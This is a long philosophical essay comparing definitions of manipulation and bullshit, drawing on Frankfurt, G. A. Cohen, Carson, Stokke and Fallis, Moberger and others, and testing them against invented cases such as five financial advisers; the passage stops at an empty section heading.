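# Manipulation and bullshit: whether the speaker's purpose or the content of what is said defines them

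## The terms of the dispute and five test cases

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that they tend to resent once they notice it, such as a guilt trip, flattery before a request, or facts picked to push someone in one direction. Bullshit is talk that is phoney or empty, whether or not it is false. Both words are everyday accusations, but philosophers took them up late. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of manipulation to the 1970s, and Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, knew of very little earlier work on bullshit. Philosophers disagree about both concepts in the same way. Some find the fault in the speaker, who does not care about truth or about the listener's reasons, or who wants something the listener does not want. Others find it in the words, or in the false beliefs and other mistakes that the words produce.

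Dina cannot decide whether to go to a party. One friend truthfully tells her that people who could help her career will be there, because he thinks she would want to know. David truthfully tells her the same thing, but he does it because he hopes to win over a friend of hers who may come if she does. The two sides disagree about whether David has manipulated Dina.

Cohen, who devised the David example, thinks the answer depends on details that the usual definitions leave out. In his view, if Dina ran into David and asked him whether she should go, he gave her good advice and did not manipulate her. If he sought her out, knowing that she was attracted to him and would take the suggestion as more than networking advice, he manipulated her. Either verdict can be disputed. But David's words are unobjectionable in both versions, and his motive is the same, so if Cohen is right, neither the words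 nor the motive alone can determine whether he manipulated her.

### The terms

In *Manipulation*, Patrick Todd (2013) imagines two people who want Valerie's money. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, who works for a charity, tells her what he takes to be the moral reasons for helping people in need. Neither of them manipulates her. Cody coerces her, which Maximilian Kiener defines in *Coercion* as using force or threats to control what a person does. Rick tries rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons or evidence and leaving her to assess them.

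Philosophers usually look for manipulation somewhere between the cases of Cody and Rick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that seem to belong there, including nagging, exaggerating the advantages of one option, threatening to sulk, and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on yours. Smiling at a clerk or dressing up for a job interview is hardly an argument or a threat either, but nobody minds it. A working definition of manipulation should therefore include only influence on a person that people commonly criticise and that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. This definition identifies the cases but does not explain what they have in common, which is what philosophers disagree about.

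Deception is easier to define. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success word, so nobody has deceived anyone unless someone ends up with a false belief. A lie, by contrast, need not be believed. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it.

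On this definition, the speaker has lied even if the statement turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery. The prisoner lied but deceived no one about where his comrade was. A speaker can also deceive without lying. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino this week, Mary has deceived him.

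Deception and manipulation overlap, but the extent of the overlap is disputed. A teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative while hiding nothing. Todd discusses the example of a man at a fork in the road who sends people asking for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. The man plainly deceives the travellers, but Todd doubts that he manipulates them. Todd suspects that the trick is too crude to count, because it relies on the general habit of trusting what strangers tell us and needs no special knowledge of the person asking.

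The word "bullshit" can refer to something people do or to what they produce by doing it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the noun two senses, roughly "rubbish" and "insincere or trivial talk". G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who invented David) observes in *Further into Bullshit* that the speaker's state of mind doesn't matter in the "rubbish" sense, since sincere people can also produce nonsense. In *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, Florian Cova (2024) calls a definition output-based if it looks only at the properties of the statement, and process-based if it looks at how the speaker came to make it. Frankfurt's definition is process-based, because he takes the essence of bullshit to be indifference to how things really are.

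### Where the fault might lie

Early in his essay, Frankfurt asks whether any utterance could be bullshit if the speaker is in the right frame of mind, or whether the utterance must have some features of its own. We can ask the same about manipulation, but we must also consider the listener, because a manipulator is trying to produce some effect in someone else. The fault could therefore lie in the speaker's aims and attitudes, the words, or the state in which the listener ends up.

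"The speaker's purpose" can refer to at least three different complaints. A con man intends to mislead. A pundit with airtime to fill may have no wish to mislead anybody but not care whether what he says is true. David is guilty of neither, since Cohen stipulates that he is too honest to give Dina anything but good reasons, but he has an end of his own that Dina does not share. A philosopher who blames "the purpose" needs to say which of these they mean, because a speaker can easily be open to one complaint and not another.

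"The content" is also ambiguous. It may mean a defect in the words or a false belief that the words produce, and either can occur without the other. Mary's answer to John is true and has no defect, but it leads him to believe something false. A paragraph of impressive gibberish is defective even if it fools nobody.

Most definitions draw on more than one of these places. Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) questions what it describes as the dominant view, that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. "Intentionally" describes the manipulator, and the rest describes what happens to the target. According to Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Robert Goodin's test is whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's "putative will", meaning roughly what they would have decided if left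 alone. Claudia Mills's manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. Even Noggle, who defines manipulation by the mistakes it induces, wrote in 1996 of an *attempt* to induce them.

Purpose and content are mixed in this way because an intention to mislead is a purpose, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without mentioning the false belief it aims to produce. So people who blame the purpose and people who blame the mistake will agree about many ordinary cases. They disagree when the purpose is bad and no mistake follows, or when there is a mistake that nobody intended.

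### What counts as manipulation, and why it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation separates two questions that people conflate in ordinary talk. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, as one might define murder as wrongful homicide, though doing so would answer both questions at once. Allen Wood objects that moral argument should start from facts about a situation that give us reasons to condemn it, and a word that already includes the condemnation cannot supply those facts. If "manipulative" just means "wrongfully influencing", then calling a salesman manipulative condemns him without giving any grounds.

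Some acts seem both manipulative and justified. Suppose an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's fears until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb. One way to accept both judgments is to say that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh that wrong. On that view, the interrogator still has a reason to prefer a method that isn't manipulative if he can find one. A weaker view holds that manipulation is presumed wrong but is sometimes not wrong at all. For example, when a footballer tricks the goalkeeper into going the wrong way, there is no wrong to outweigh, because misdirection is part of the game.

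The answers still constrain each other. Someone who counts every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and who holds that manipulation is always wrong, must also condemn the smile at the clerk. Philosophers also differ over how much weight to give the word's negative connotation. According to Noggle, one can follow Marcia Baron and treat the common disapproval of manipulation as a fact that a theory has to explain, or follow Wood in using the word descriptively and making the moral assessment afterwards. This difference matters when comparing verdicts, because a philosopher who denies that David manipulated Dina may still think badly of him.

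### Five advisers

In the first four cases, an adviser who works on commission tells a client that a fund has beaten the market for ten years. The lying adviser knows that the claim is false. The careless adviser has not checked and does not care whether it is true. The strategic adviser knows that the claim is true and a good reason for this client to buy, but he makes it only because it will sell the fund, and he would have said something false if that had worked better. The mistaken adviser believes the claim on good evidence and wants the client to do well, but the claim is false. In the fifth case, the paternalistic adviser earns nothing and does not mention the fund, but he exaggerates the poverty of old age so that the client will save.

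(Anyone who has read the small print on an investment product will doubt that ten good years are much of a reason to buy. In the strategic adviser's case they are, by stipulation.)

The lying adviser and the mistaken adviser use the same words, and the client ends up with the same false belief and loses the same money. The cases differ only in the speaker, who on the traditional definition lies in one and makes an honest error in the other. If the fault lay entirely in the words or in the client's false belief, the two advisers would be equally at fault. That may be tolerable for an account of bullshit, since it is not absurd to say that a sincere man can talk rubbish, but it is much harder to accept for manipulation. Even the lying adviser is a less certain example of manipulation than he seems. If Todd is right about the man at the fork in the road, a plain lie about a fund may be only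 deception, unless the adviser has also studied his client and chosen the lie to suit him.

If the careless adviser has no belief either way about the fund, the standard definitions don't clearly settle whether he lies or deceives. He does not lie in the traditional sense, because he isn't saying something he believes to be false. He does lie under a looser definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying also quotes, which requires only that the speaker not believe what he says. The same entry describes a man who has no opinion about the condition of a bridge and convinces someone that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. This man deceives under Thomas Carson's definition, which requires only that the belief be false and that the deceiver not think it true. By that standard, the adviser deceives his client about the fund if it did badly but not if it did well,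 even though his attitude is the same in both cases.

The strategic adviser does what David does, but without David's honesty. What he says is true, the client comes to believe something true, and the reason is a good one. If the client knows about the commission, he need not even be mistaken about the adviser's motives. To the client this looks like rational persuasion, and whether it is depends on whether a speaker's purpose can spoil a good reason. Some people who value truth only as a means seem innocent. Cova mentions a student who gives correct answers purely for the grade, and a scientist who scrupulously checks his theories because only true ones will win him a Nobel Prize. He thinks it would be strange to call either of them a bullshitter. But the scientist has to be right to win his prize, while the adviser only has to make the sale to earn his commission, which is why the case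 includes what he would have said otherwise.

The paternalistic adviser intends to mislead, but not for a selfish end. He makes old age sound worse than he believes it to be, and the client is better off for having listened. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the victim, the adviser would be doing nothing wrong, which most people find implausible. It is less clear whether he and the client want the same thing. The client presumably wants to be comfortable at eighty, but also wanted to spend the money this year. If we go by the client's wish to spend, Goodin's test counts the adviser's conduct as manipulation, because the client would have spent the money without his influence.

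## Bullshit as indifference to truth

The careless adviser, who says the fund beat the market without knowing or caring whether it did, is close to what Frankfurt means by a bullshitter. Nearly every later philosopher of bullshit starts from his essay. It first appeared in a quarterly in 1986, and was reissued in 2005 as a very small book that spent 27 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Frankfurt warned that people often use the word just as a term of abuse and that any crisp definition would leave something out, so he uses examples, some of them odd.

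### The orator, the dog and the bull session

Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who goes on bombastically about "our great and blessed country" and its divinely guided founders. The orator would be lying only if he wanted his audience to believe things about American history that he thinks are false. But he doesn't much care what they believe about the founders. He wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about the nation's origins. Frankfurt thinks this case fits the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug, on which the speaker misrepresents his own thoughts or feelings without quite lying. But he thinks the definition misses the essence of bullshit, which he looks for in an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein.

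Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him while recovering from a tonsil operation that she felt like a run-over dog. He was disgusted, and replied that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt half doubts the story (perhaps Wittgenstein was making a joke that failed), but he asks what Wittgenstein would have been objecting to if he was serious. Pascal gave a description far more specific than anything she knew, without considering whether it was accurate. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a slip either. Her fault, as Wittgenstein saw it, was that she was "not even trying" to get things right. Frankfurt takes this indifference to be the essence of bullshit.

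The example is a strange basis for a definition, since hardly anyone would blame Pascal, and Frankfurt agrees that the reaction was absurdly intolerant. But it helps show what sort of laxity he has in mind. Bullshit can be carefully crafted. Advertisers and political consultants, whose work Frankfurt counts among the classic specimens, use polling and psychological testing to get every word exactly right, but they take no such care over whether what they say is true.

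Indifference to truth isn't enough to make talk bullshit. In a bull session, people try out opinions about religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound and see how others react. Everyone understands that the speakers may not believe what they are saying. Their talk is loosely tied to the truth, as bullshit is, but Frankfurt doesn't count it as bullshit because nobody pretends otherwise. Jonathan Webber makes a similar point about jokes in *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (Cardiff University, 2018). Someone who tells a joke about a horse walking into a bar doesn't know or care whether it happened, and doesn't hide this.

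Cova states two conditions for bullshit: the speaker does not care whether what he asserts is true, and he tries to deceive us by hiding this indifference.

### Liars and counterfeiters

A liar must think he knows what is true, and he must make his falsehood fit the true things around it to avoid detection. The bullshitter has more freedom. Frankfurt quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father advised him never to tell a lie when he could "bullshit [his] way through", and notes that this advice describes a whole programme of talk, in which the speaker will make up the context too if he needs to.

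According to Frankfurt, the liar and the bullshitter both misrepresent themselves as trying to tell the truth. The liar hides his wish that we believe something he thinks false, while the bullshitter hides that he is trying neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. Frankfurt adds that for most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason against making it, even if a weak one. For the rare person whom Augustine called a real liar, who lies for the pleasure of it, falsity is a reason in favour, and for the bullshitter it is no reason either way.

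This is why bullshit can be true. A counterfeit may be an exact copy of the real thing, and its fault lies in how someone made it. If the fund did beat the market, the careless adviser told his client the truth, but on Frankfurt's account he was still bullshitting, because he would have said it whether or not it was true. The comparison also suggests that any utterance could be bullshit if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, since it is hard to see what could rule an utterance out if the fault lies entirely in how it was made.

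Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, presents two of Frankfurt's remarks about the bullshitter's frame of mind as a puzzle. One is that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, needs no conviction about what is true, so a bullshitter may have one. The other is that indifference to truth is the essence of bullshit. Reitsma imagines an advertising team with a weight-loss pill that nobody has shown to be safe. Their commercial suggests, without saying so, that scientists have approved the pill. Winnie, who is on the team, knows that the suggestion is false. Her colleague Edwina has worked tirelessly on the wording and has never thought about the pill's safety. Reitsma wants to call both of them bullshitters, so he drops the indifference requirement and defines one common variety of bullshitting as deceptive insinuation, which means conveying a falsehood without stating it.

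That makes Winnie's case easy, but it changes the charge against her to an ordinary intention to mislead. It also makes Edwina's case harder, because on the traditional definition a deceiver must believe that what she conveys is false, and Edwina has no belief about the pill. Perhaps she deceives viewers by suggesting that somebody has checked. But then she is hiding her lack of interest in the truth, which is how Frankfurt describes the bullshitter.

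Frankfurt later settled part of the puzzle in a 2002 reply, quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis 2025). He presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is. If they also happen to know something damaging about the product, they end up lying as well as bullshitting. So indifference, in his sense, is compatible with having a belief, since a person can know that something is false and say it for reasons unrelated to its falsity.

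A bullshitter's indifference to truth can also be limited to one subject. Edwina, as Reitsma says, may care deeply about baseball trivia or the history of Dutch football while caring nothing for the truth about the pill. *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy* (Moberger 2020) gives the example of someone who has no interest in whether Saturn's atmosphere contains methane but who would very much want to get it right if he had to make a statement about it. He is not a bullshitter, because he cares whether his own statements are true.

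The condition that a bullshitter hides his indifference has had less attention, and brazen politicians pose a problem for it. Kenyon and Saul remark that Donald Trump and Boris Johnson often seem uninterested even in making their falsehoods plausible. Strictly by the definition, a speaker who doesn't hide his indifference isn't bullshitting, though "bullshit" is the first word many people would use for what he says. But Kenyon and Saul also note that many Republicans still trust Trump, so his indifference may not be obvious to everyone.

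### Speakers who say only true things

Thomas Carson disputes the condition that a bullshitter must be indifferent to the truth. In an example that Cova reproduces, someone asks a politician whether she would be willing to nominate Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision (since overturned) that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. She opposes abortion but doesn't want to lose the voters who support the right to it. She replies that this is only one of many things that matter in choosing a justice. She adds that the Court is a venerable institution, as the Founding Fathers intended, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding mind and adequate experience who shares her philosophy of following the Constitution as it is written.

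It is hard to find anything in this to correct. Many things do matter in choosing a justice, and she presumably would want a clever one. She has made sure of this, because she does not want anyone to catch her saying something false on television. She therefore cares whether her statements are true, and Frankfurt's first condition fails. She is hiding something, but it is her position on *Roe*. Yet Carson calls her answer bullshit, and it is easy to see why, since the person who asked has learned almost nothing about the one thing he wanted to know. (An attentive listener might guess her position from the remark about following the Constitution as written, which American conservatives are fond of. But she hasn't stated it.)

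According to Cova, Jörg Meibauer disagrees with Carson and denies that such evasions are bullshit, because the speaker is not indifferent to truth. This defends Frankfurt's definition by assuming it, so it will not persuade anyone who thought the case was a counterexample. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, also leaves evasive answers outside his account, but for a more modest reason. He says that people judge particular cases differently, so a definition that explains many of their judgments may be the best we can hope for.

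Frankfurt's own text provides the basis for a better defence. He writes that the bullshitter attends to the facts only insofar as they bear on his interest in getting away with what he says. Carson's politician attends to them for just that reason. Perhaps, then, we should count speakers as indifferent to truth unless they care about it for its own sake.

Cova argues that this amendment would count far too many people as bullshitters, including his exam student and his Nobel-seeking scientist. Johnson (2010) makes an earlier version of the argument in *Bullshit Advertising*, where the person wrongly counted is a game-show contestant who tries to give true answers because she wants the prize money. The amendment would also make bullshitters of most liars, who lie to get something, such as a sale or a quiet evening, and care no more for falsehood as such than for truth. Only Augustine's real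 liars would be lying without bullshitting, so the contrast Frankfurt carefully drew between lying and bullshitting would almost disappear.

So the defender of Frankfurt has to choose. If caring about truth for an ulterior motive is enough to escape the charge, then careful spin escapes it, including the politician's answer and the inflated but accurate menus and CVs that Cova has in mind. If it isn't enough, the ambitious scientist is a bullshitter and so are most liars. (Don Fallis once accepted the conclusion about liars, in 2015. Two years later he and Andreas Stokke argued against it.)

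There may be a position between the two options. The scientist's motive is selfish, but it ties what he says closely to the truth, because a false theory is no use to him. The politician's concern for truth only stops her from saying certain things, and within that limit she can say anything that fills the time and offends nobody. One could say that truth guides the scientist but only restrains the politician, and Frankfurt does speak of the motive that guides and controls what the bullshitter says. Carson's politician would then count as a bullshitter, and the scientist would not. This would not help with Cova's menus, because their writer chose a different grand name for each dish according to what was in it.

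### Indifference to the question

Stokke and Fallis responded to Carson in 2017 by changing what the bullshitter is indifferent to. They think of informative conversation as inquiry, a cooperative project in which people gradually pool true information to find out what the world is like. Following the linguist Craige Roberts, they divide an inquiry into questions under discussion. These are the questions people are trying to answer at a given moment in the conversation, such as when the bus leaves or whether John has done his homework.

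A speaker is bullshitting *relative to a question* if and only if she offers a claim as an answer to it but is concerned neither to give an answer that is true, going by her evidence, nor to give one that is false, going by her evidence. An honest speaker has the first concern, and a liar, on the 2017 view, has the second, at least in the sense that she believes a particular answer is false and wants it accepted.

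The politician was asked whether she would nominate supporters of *Roe*, but her remarks would be a reasonable contribution if the question were what she looks for in a judge. She doesn't mind whether they give a true or false answer to the question she was asked, and would rather they didn't answer it at all. She does care that each sentence is true, but that is not one of the two concerns in the definition. So Stokke and Fallis can agree with Carson that she is bullshitting and with Frankfurt that bullshitters are indifferent to truth. The wording poses a small difficulty, because the definition applies only to someone who offers a claim as an answer, and the politician is trying not to answer. For the definition to cover her, it must be enough that she presents her remarks where an answer belongs.

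Cova objects that the 2017 definition is too broad. In his example, a philosophy student has heard that other specialists do not share his teacher's reading of some Great Philosopher. He makes no effort to find out who is right, because he only wants to pass and never hear of this philosopher again. In the exam he writes what the teacher wants to read. Since he answers a question without caring whether his answer is true, the definition implies that he bullshitted his way through the exam, which Cova finds very strange. One could reply that an exam is not an inquiry, since the examiner already has an answer in mind. But Cova points out that the definition would then also fail to cover another of Carson's examples of bullshit, which involves a student taking an exam.

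In the other counterexample, Bob has a medical condition that gives him very good days and very bad ones. He has grown tired of people asking how he is and always says "fine" without much thought. Cova denies that Bob is bullshitting, and adds that by the same definition everyone who says "fine" automatically is bullshitting. These two cases seem different. When an acquaintance asks how you are in passing, probably neither of you is trying to find anything out, so there may be no question under discussion. Bob's friends do want to know how he is. He is putting them off with an answer he hasn't checked against the facts, and a close friend might well tell him to stop bullshitting. That wouldn't make Bob a bad person, any more than it made Fania Pascal one.

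Stokke and Fallis return to liars in their 2025 paper with three examples. Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's for dinner, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at this time of year, though she believes the opposite. An orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, though she has researched it and thinks it is false. All three are lying. The orator is also bullshitting, because she doesn't care what her audience believes about Washington. Jerry seems to be only lying. It is less clear whether Louise is also bullshitting.

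By the 2017 definition Louise is no bullshitter, because she has opened a small inquiry about the weather in Chicago and is steering it towards an answer she has chosen. But it is tempting to put her with the orator, and Stokke and Fallis now explore a test that would do so. Take a speaker, a claim, and the reasons for which she makes it. She is not guided by the truth if both of these hold:

- if she believed the claim to be true, she would make it for those reasons;
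- if she believed the claim to be false, she would make it for those same reasons.

To sell the umbrella, Louise would say that it always rains in Chicago, whether or not she believed it. Even if she did believe it, Tom could complain that she was only saying it to make the sale. Jerry is different, at least on the most natural way of filling in his story. To avoid hurting Ben's feelings, he says that he is seeing his mother. If he really were seeing her, he would say so because it was true, and it would be bizarre for Ben to object that he was only saying it to get out of dinner.

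Stokke and Fallis propose this tentatively, and they concede in a note that if Jerry's overriding aim is to avoid the dinner, he is arguably bullshitting too. Whether he is bullshitting can therefore depend on a detail of his motives that Ben cannot detect.

The test is still useful for the cases that produced the dilemma. It counts the strategic adviser as bullshitting, even though he knows his claim is true, because he would have made the same claim for the same reason if he had thought it false. It excludes the ambitious scientist, because he would drop a theory that he came to think false. Unfortunately, it also excludes the politician, who would not have made her remarks if she had believed them false. Because the test includes Louise but not Carson's example, it can't simply replace the 2017 definition. Nor does it exempt Bob or the student with the Great Philosopher, who would say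 the same thing for the same reason whatever they believed.

### Bullshitters who say "probably"

Bullshitters often sound cautious. In *Fighting falsity*, Aird (2025) collects posts from polemicists on the social media site X who comment on nearly everything, tens or hundreds of times a day. One says attendance at a Trump rally "might" pass 100,000, above a photograph of about 10,000 people; the final figure was 21,000. Another claims Google removed a red dragon from its map of the constellation Virgo, and that it is "probably" the beast from the Book of Revelation. Aird calls this hedged bullshitting and thinks it refutes both Frankfurt's account and the 2017 definition.

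Aird's argument begins with hedging. If someone says "Kenji ate the ragù", you can ask how they know. If they add "I think", you can only ask why they think so, because they have signalled that they don't claim to know. By hedging, the speaker warns the listener that the claim may be false, which gives the statement an explicit connection with truth. But on the accounts Aird is attacking, bullshit has no connection with truth, so it should be impossible to hedge one's bullshit, yet people do so all the time.

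It isn't clear that the two claims conflict, since a hedge's connection with truth lies in what the words convey, while bullshit's lack of connection lies in the speaker's motives. Aird insists that a hedge presents the speaker as less than certain whatever he thinks or intends. Someone can therefore add "probably" while caring as little about the probabilities as about the facts about Virgo. For Frankfurt, the hedge would be more fakery, because the speaker is only pretending to have scruples. Hedged bullshit does show that a speaker can admit he doesn't know and still conceal that he doesn't care about the truth. Aird is also surely right that it is useful, since a person who only said "might" has little to take back when the crowd turns out to be 21,000.

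Frankfurt noticed that we tend to shrug at bullshit where a lie would outrage us, and he left the explanation as an exercise for the reader. Zubia Landa (2025) offers one in *On bullshit and lies*. Working from a taxonomy of examples, she argues that bullshitters are indifferent to what she calls discursive responsibility, roughly the responsibility for what one says that normally pushes a speaker to care about truth. Liars have to take on this responsibility, while the tolerance shown to bullshitters lets them avoid it. She suggests that this tolerance may depend on the context, how the speaker constructs the utterance, and the speaker's social position.

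A well-placed "probably" looks like a case of construction, and a Fourth of July speech is a context in which nobody expects the speaker to cite sources. Carson's politician might also fit, since she words her answer so that no one can hold her to a position. But someone who works that hard to avoid being held to a position doesn't seem indifferent to it.

### Carelessness in place of indifference

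A sincere astrologer believes in her horoscopes, wants her clients to know the truth about their lives, and would be upset to learn that she had misled anyone. Many people call astrology bullshit without asking whether astrologers are sincere, and would not change their minds on learning that they were. If they are right, some bullshit comes from people who care about truth for its own sake. Neither Carson's examples nor the dilemma shows this, because the speakers in them have ulterior motives.

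Johnson calls one kind of bullshit "culpably confused." He begins with a student who writes an extremely muddled essay but could have done better. She wants a good grade and knows she needs to say true things to get it, so she is not indifferent to truth. Teachers still call the essay bullshit, but they take the word back if they come to think it was the best she could do. Johnson infers that bullshit involves blame, and blame requires ability. Someone who has lost his reason may rave without any concern for truth, but it would be odd to call his ravings bullshit, because he isn't capable of that concern.

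Johnson's definition, which Cova quotes, has four conditions. A person bullshits when (1) she asserts something, outright or by implication; (2) a competing interest has displaced or outranked any impartial interest in what is true, either as she speaks or earlier, when she came to accept the claim; (3) nothing excuses this; and (4) if she makes the claim outright, she does not believe it to be false. The second condition covers how she formed the belief, so Johnson's definition includes the astrologer, who may have been honest with every client but may have accepted astrology because it was comforting or made her feel wise.

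The definition depends heavily on the word "impartial". Johnson wants to exclude the scientist who wants a Nobel Prize, who puts fame above truth and so might seem to fit the definition. He can say that the scientist is impartial in the sense that matters, because the scientist will accept whichever theory the evidence favours. The last part of the definition is harder to defend. It excludes anyone who states outright what she believes to be false, including the advertisers who, as Frankfurt came to accept, lie and bullshit at once.

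Moberger's account doesn't require a competing interest. He distinguishes being indifferent to the truth of one's statements from being *unconscientious* about it. Someone can want very much to be right but take no care to be, and he thinks astrologers are like this. He defines bullshit as a culpable lack of epistemic conscientiousness, meaning a blameworthy failure to take proper care over whether one's claims are true. He finds some support in Frankfurt's own words, because the complaint against Pascal was that she spoke "thoughtlessly", which doesn't obviously require indifference. He also objects to the 2017 definition on the grounds that astrologers may care a good deal about evidence, even though theirs consists of anecdotes they picked because they fit.

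Everyone is careless sometimes, so Moberger needs a threshold for how much carelessness counts as bullshit, and he admits that he can't state it precisely. His rule of thumb is to look for classic fallacies, such as straw men and cherry-picking, that occur systematically rather than occasionally. His account also implies that a claim's content never makes it bullshit. The belief that the Earth is flat is bullshit today but was presumably rational for prehistoric people. Similarly, a self-help cult might dogmatically accept a claim about human health that, unknown to its members, doctors accept on good grounds. The claim would be bullshit when the cult's members accept it but not when the doctors do.

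Briciu's proposal is similar, but he frames it in terms of a rule of conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers expect one another to follow certain maxims, including the maxim not to say things they lack adequate evidence for. Briciu takes bullshitting to be a careless breach of this maxim. In an example he borrows from Stokke, Lisa is planning a fishing trip with two friends. One of them hopes the fishing will be good, and Lisa, who has no idea, exclaims that it is outstanding there. She badly wants this to be true, so she isn't indifferent to whether it is, but in her excitement she speaks as if she knew.

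Briciu holds that how much evidence is adequate depends on the subject and on the standards in force in the conversation. He also extends the charge of bullshit to what speakers imply. For example, when asked whether Smith has a girlfriend, Bea replies that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. She knows this is true, but she has no idea whether he is seeing anyone. She suggests that he is because she wants to look well informed.

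All three versions give the expected verdict on the sincere astrologer, provided she had the chance to know better. Cova's invented case of John is harder for them to explain. John generally trusts documentaries. He watches one that says homeopathy can cure cancer, believes it, and repeats it in conversation. In a parallel case, the documentary says that homeopathy does not work, and he believes and repeats that. He checks neither claim. Cova thinks it right to say that John is spouting bullshit in the first case but odd to say so in the second, even though John took the same amount of care in both.

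Someone who defines bullshit by the speaker's carelessness has to treat the two Johns alike. If trusting a documentary is careless enough to count, the John who says homeopathy doesn't work is bullshitting too, and so is almost anyone who talks about evolution without having studied it. If it isn't, neither John is bullshitting, not even the one who says homeopathy cures cancer. Briciu's variable standards don't separate them, at least if the difference has to lie in the speaker, because the subject and the conversation can be the same in both cases and the documentaries may have looked equally respectable.

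The best reply is to accept that neither John is bullshitting, but deny that this settles whether what he says is bullshit. Webber, writing for Cardiff University, discusses people who share a fake news story after a reputable outlet has fallen for it. They were right to trust the outlet and weren't negligent, but they are spreading bullshit. He solves this by defining the verb first. To bullshit is to *produce* bullshit, and bullshit is whatever bullshitting produces, so a person can speak bullshit that someone else made. Moberger similarly suggests that we may use the verb more narrowly than the noun. This distinction also answers part of G. A. Cohen's complaint that honest people utter bullshit, since the honest person may have got it from someone who was bullshitting.

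On this view, John's words about cancer are bullshit if somebody further back, perhaps the maker of the documentary, was bullshitting. Whether anybody was depends on which account of bullshitting we adopt. Webber himself suggests that a bullshitter neither believes nor disbelieves what he says. If every homeopath, including the first, has believed in homeopathy, then by that account nobody in the chain was bullshitting and John's claim is not bullshit. Moberger handles this case better because he can blame the homeopaths for how they form their beliefs, even if they are sincere.

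But suppose the maker of the *other* documentary knew nothing about homeopathy and, because a sceptical film would be easier to sell, guessed that it doesn't work. Then the second John is speaking bullshit too, although what he says is true and any doctor could have told him the same. Listeners couldn't tell from the two Johns' words whether one or both were repeating bullshit, and would have to find out how the films were made.

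## Bullshit as a defect in what is said

If John's remark about homeopathy is bullshit only because somebody further back was bullshitting, nobody can identify bullshit without tracing its source. In practice, people usually decide from the paragraph or speech alone. G. A. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, argues that this is the right approach for one kind of bullshit, because the fault is in the text and the writer may be innocent.

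### Honest Marxists

In 1968 Cohen read two books by the French Marxist Louis Althusser, whose school promised to make Marxism conceptually rigorous. They captivated him, but not for long. Lewis, in *Is There Less Bullshit in For Marx than in Reading Capital?*, retells Cohen's own account of the break. Cohen noticed that the Althusserians praised rigour more than they practised it. He also met a "tough American philosopher" who made him explain one of his own sentences. Cohen had said that the rich capitalist's mistress doesn't love him because of his money, since what she loves is the money itself. The American wanted to know exactly what that meant and how anyone could tell whether it was true. (Lewis finds the story a bit too tidy, and notes that this conversation took place before Cohen had read the books.)

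Cova quotes Cohen's complaint that the school's ideas were attractive on the surface, but that readers often couldn't work out whether its theses were true. Some theses could be read either as true but dull claims or as exciting but obviously false ones. A reader who didn't separate the two readings wrongly believed they had learned something both exciting and true.

But Cohen didn't think these writers were all frauds. His main example of bullshit is a sentence by Étienne Balibar, who worked with Althusser. Balibar describes dialectic as a form of explanation suited to "the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen remarks that this can sound pretty good if you read it quickly, and that the remedy is to read it more slowly. Because he knew Balibar to be an honest thinker, he could not attribute the fault to indifference to truth.

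Cohen distinguishes two dictionary senses of "bullshit". Frankfurt's bullshit belongs to the "insincere talk" sense and Cohen's to the "rubbish" sense, in which we explain what a bullshitter is by reference to the bullshit he produces. Cohen compares this with lying, where we explain a liar as someone who aims at falsehood, rather than explaining falsehood as what liars aim at. Similarly, one sort of bullshitter aims at bullshit, and he may miss and talk sense by accident. Another sort simply tends to produce it, as a weedkiller kills weeds without intending to. A lover of truth can also say sincerely that she isn't sure whether what she is about to say is bullshit.

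Cohen did not offer this as a refutation of Frankfurt. His first draft used academic examples against Frankfurt's account, but he came to think that the two of them were interested in different things with the same name. Frankfurt was describing an activity found mostly in everyday life, while Cohen was describing a product found mostly in universities. Cohen still objected to Frankfurt's use of the word "essence", since Frankfurt had begun by admitting that people use "bullshit" for many different things.

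### Unclarifiable unclarity

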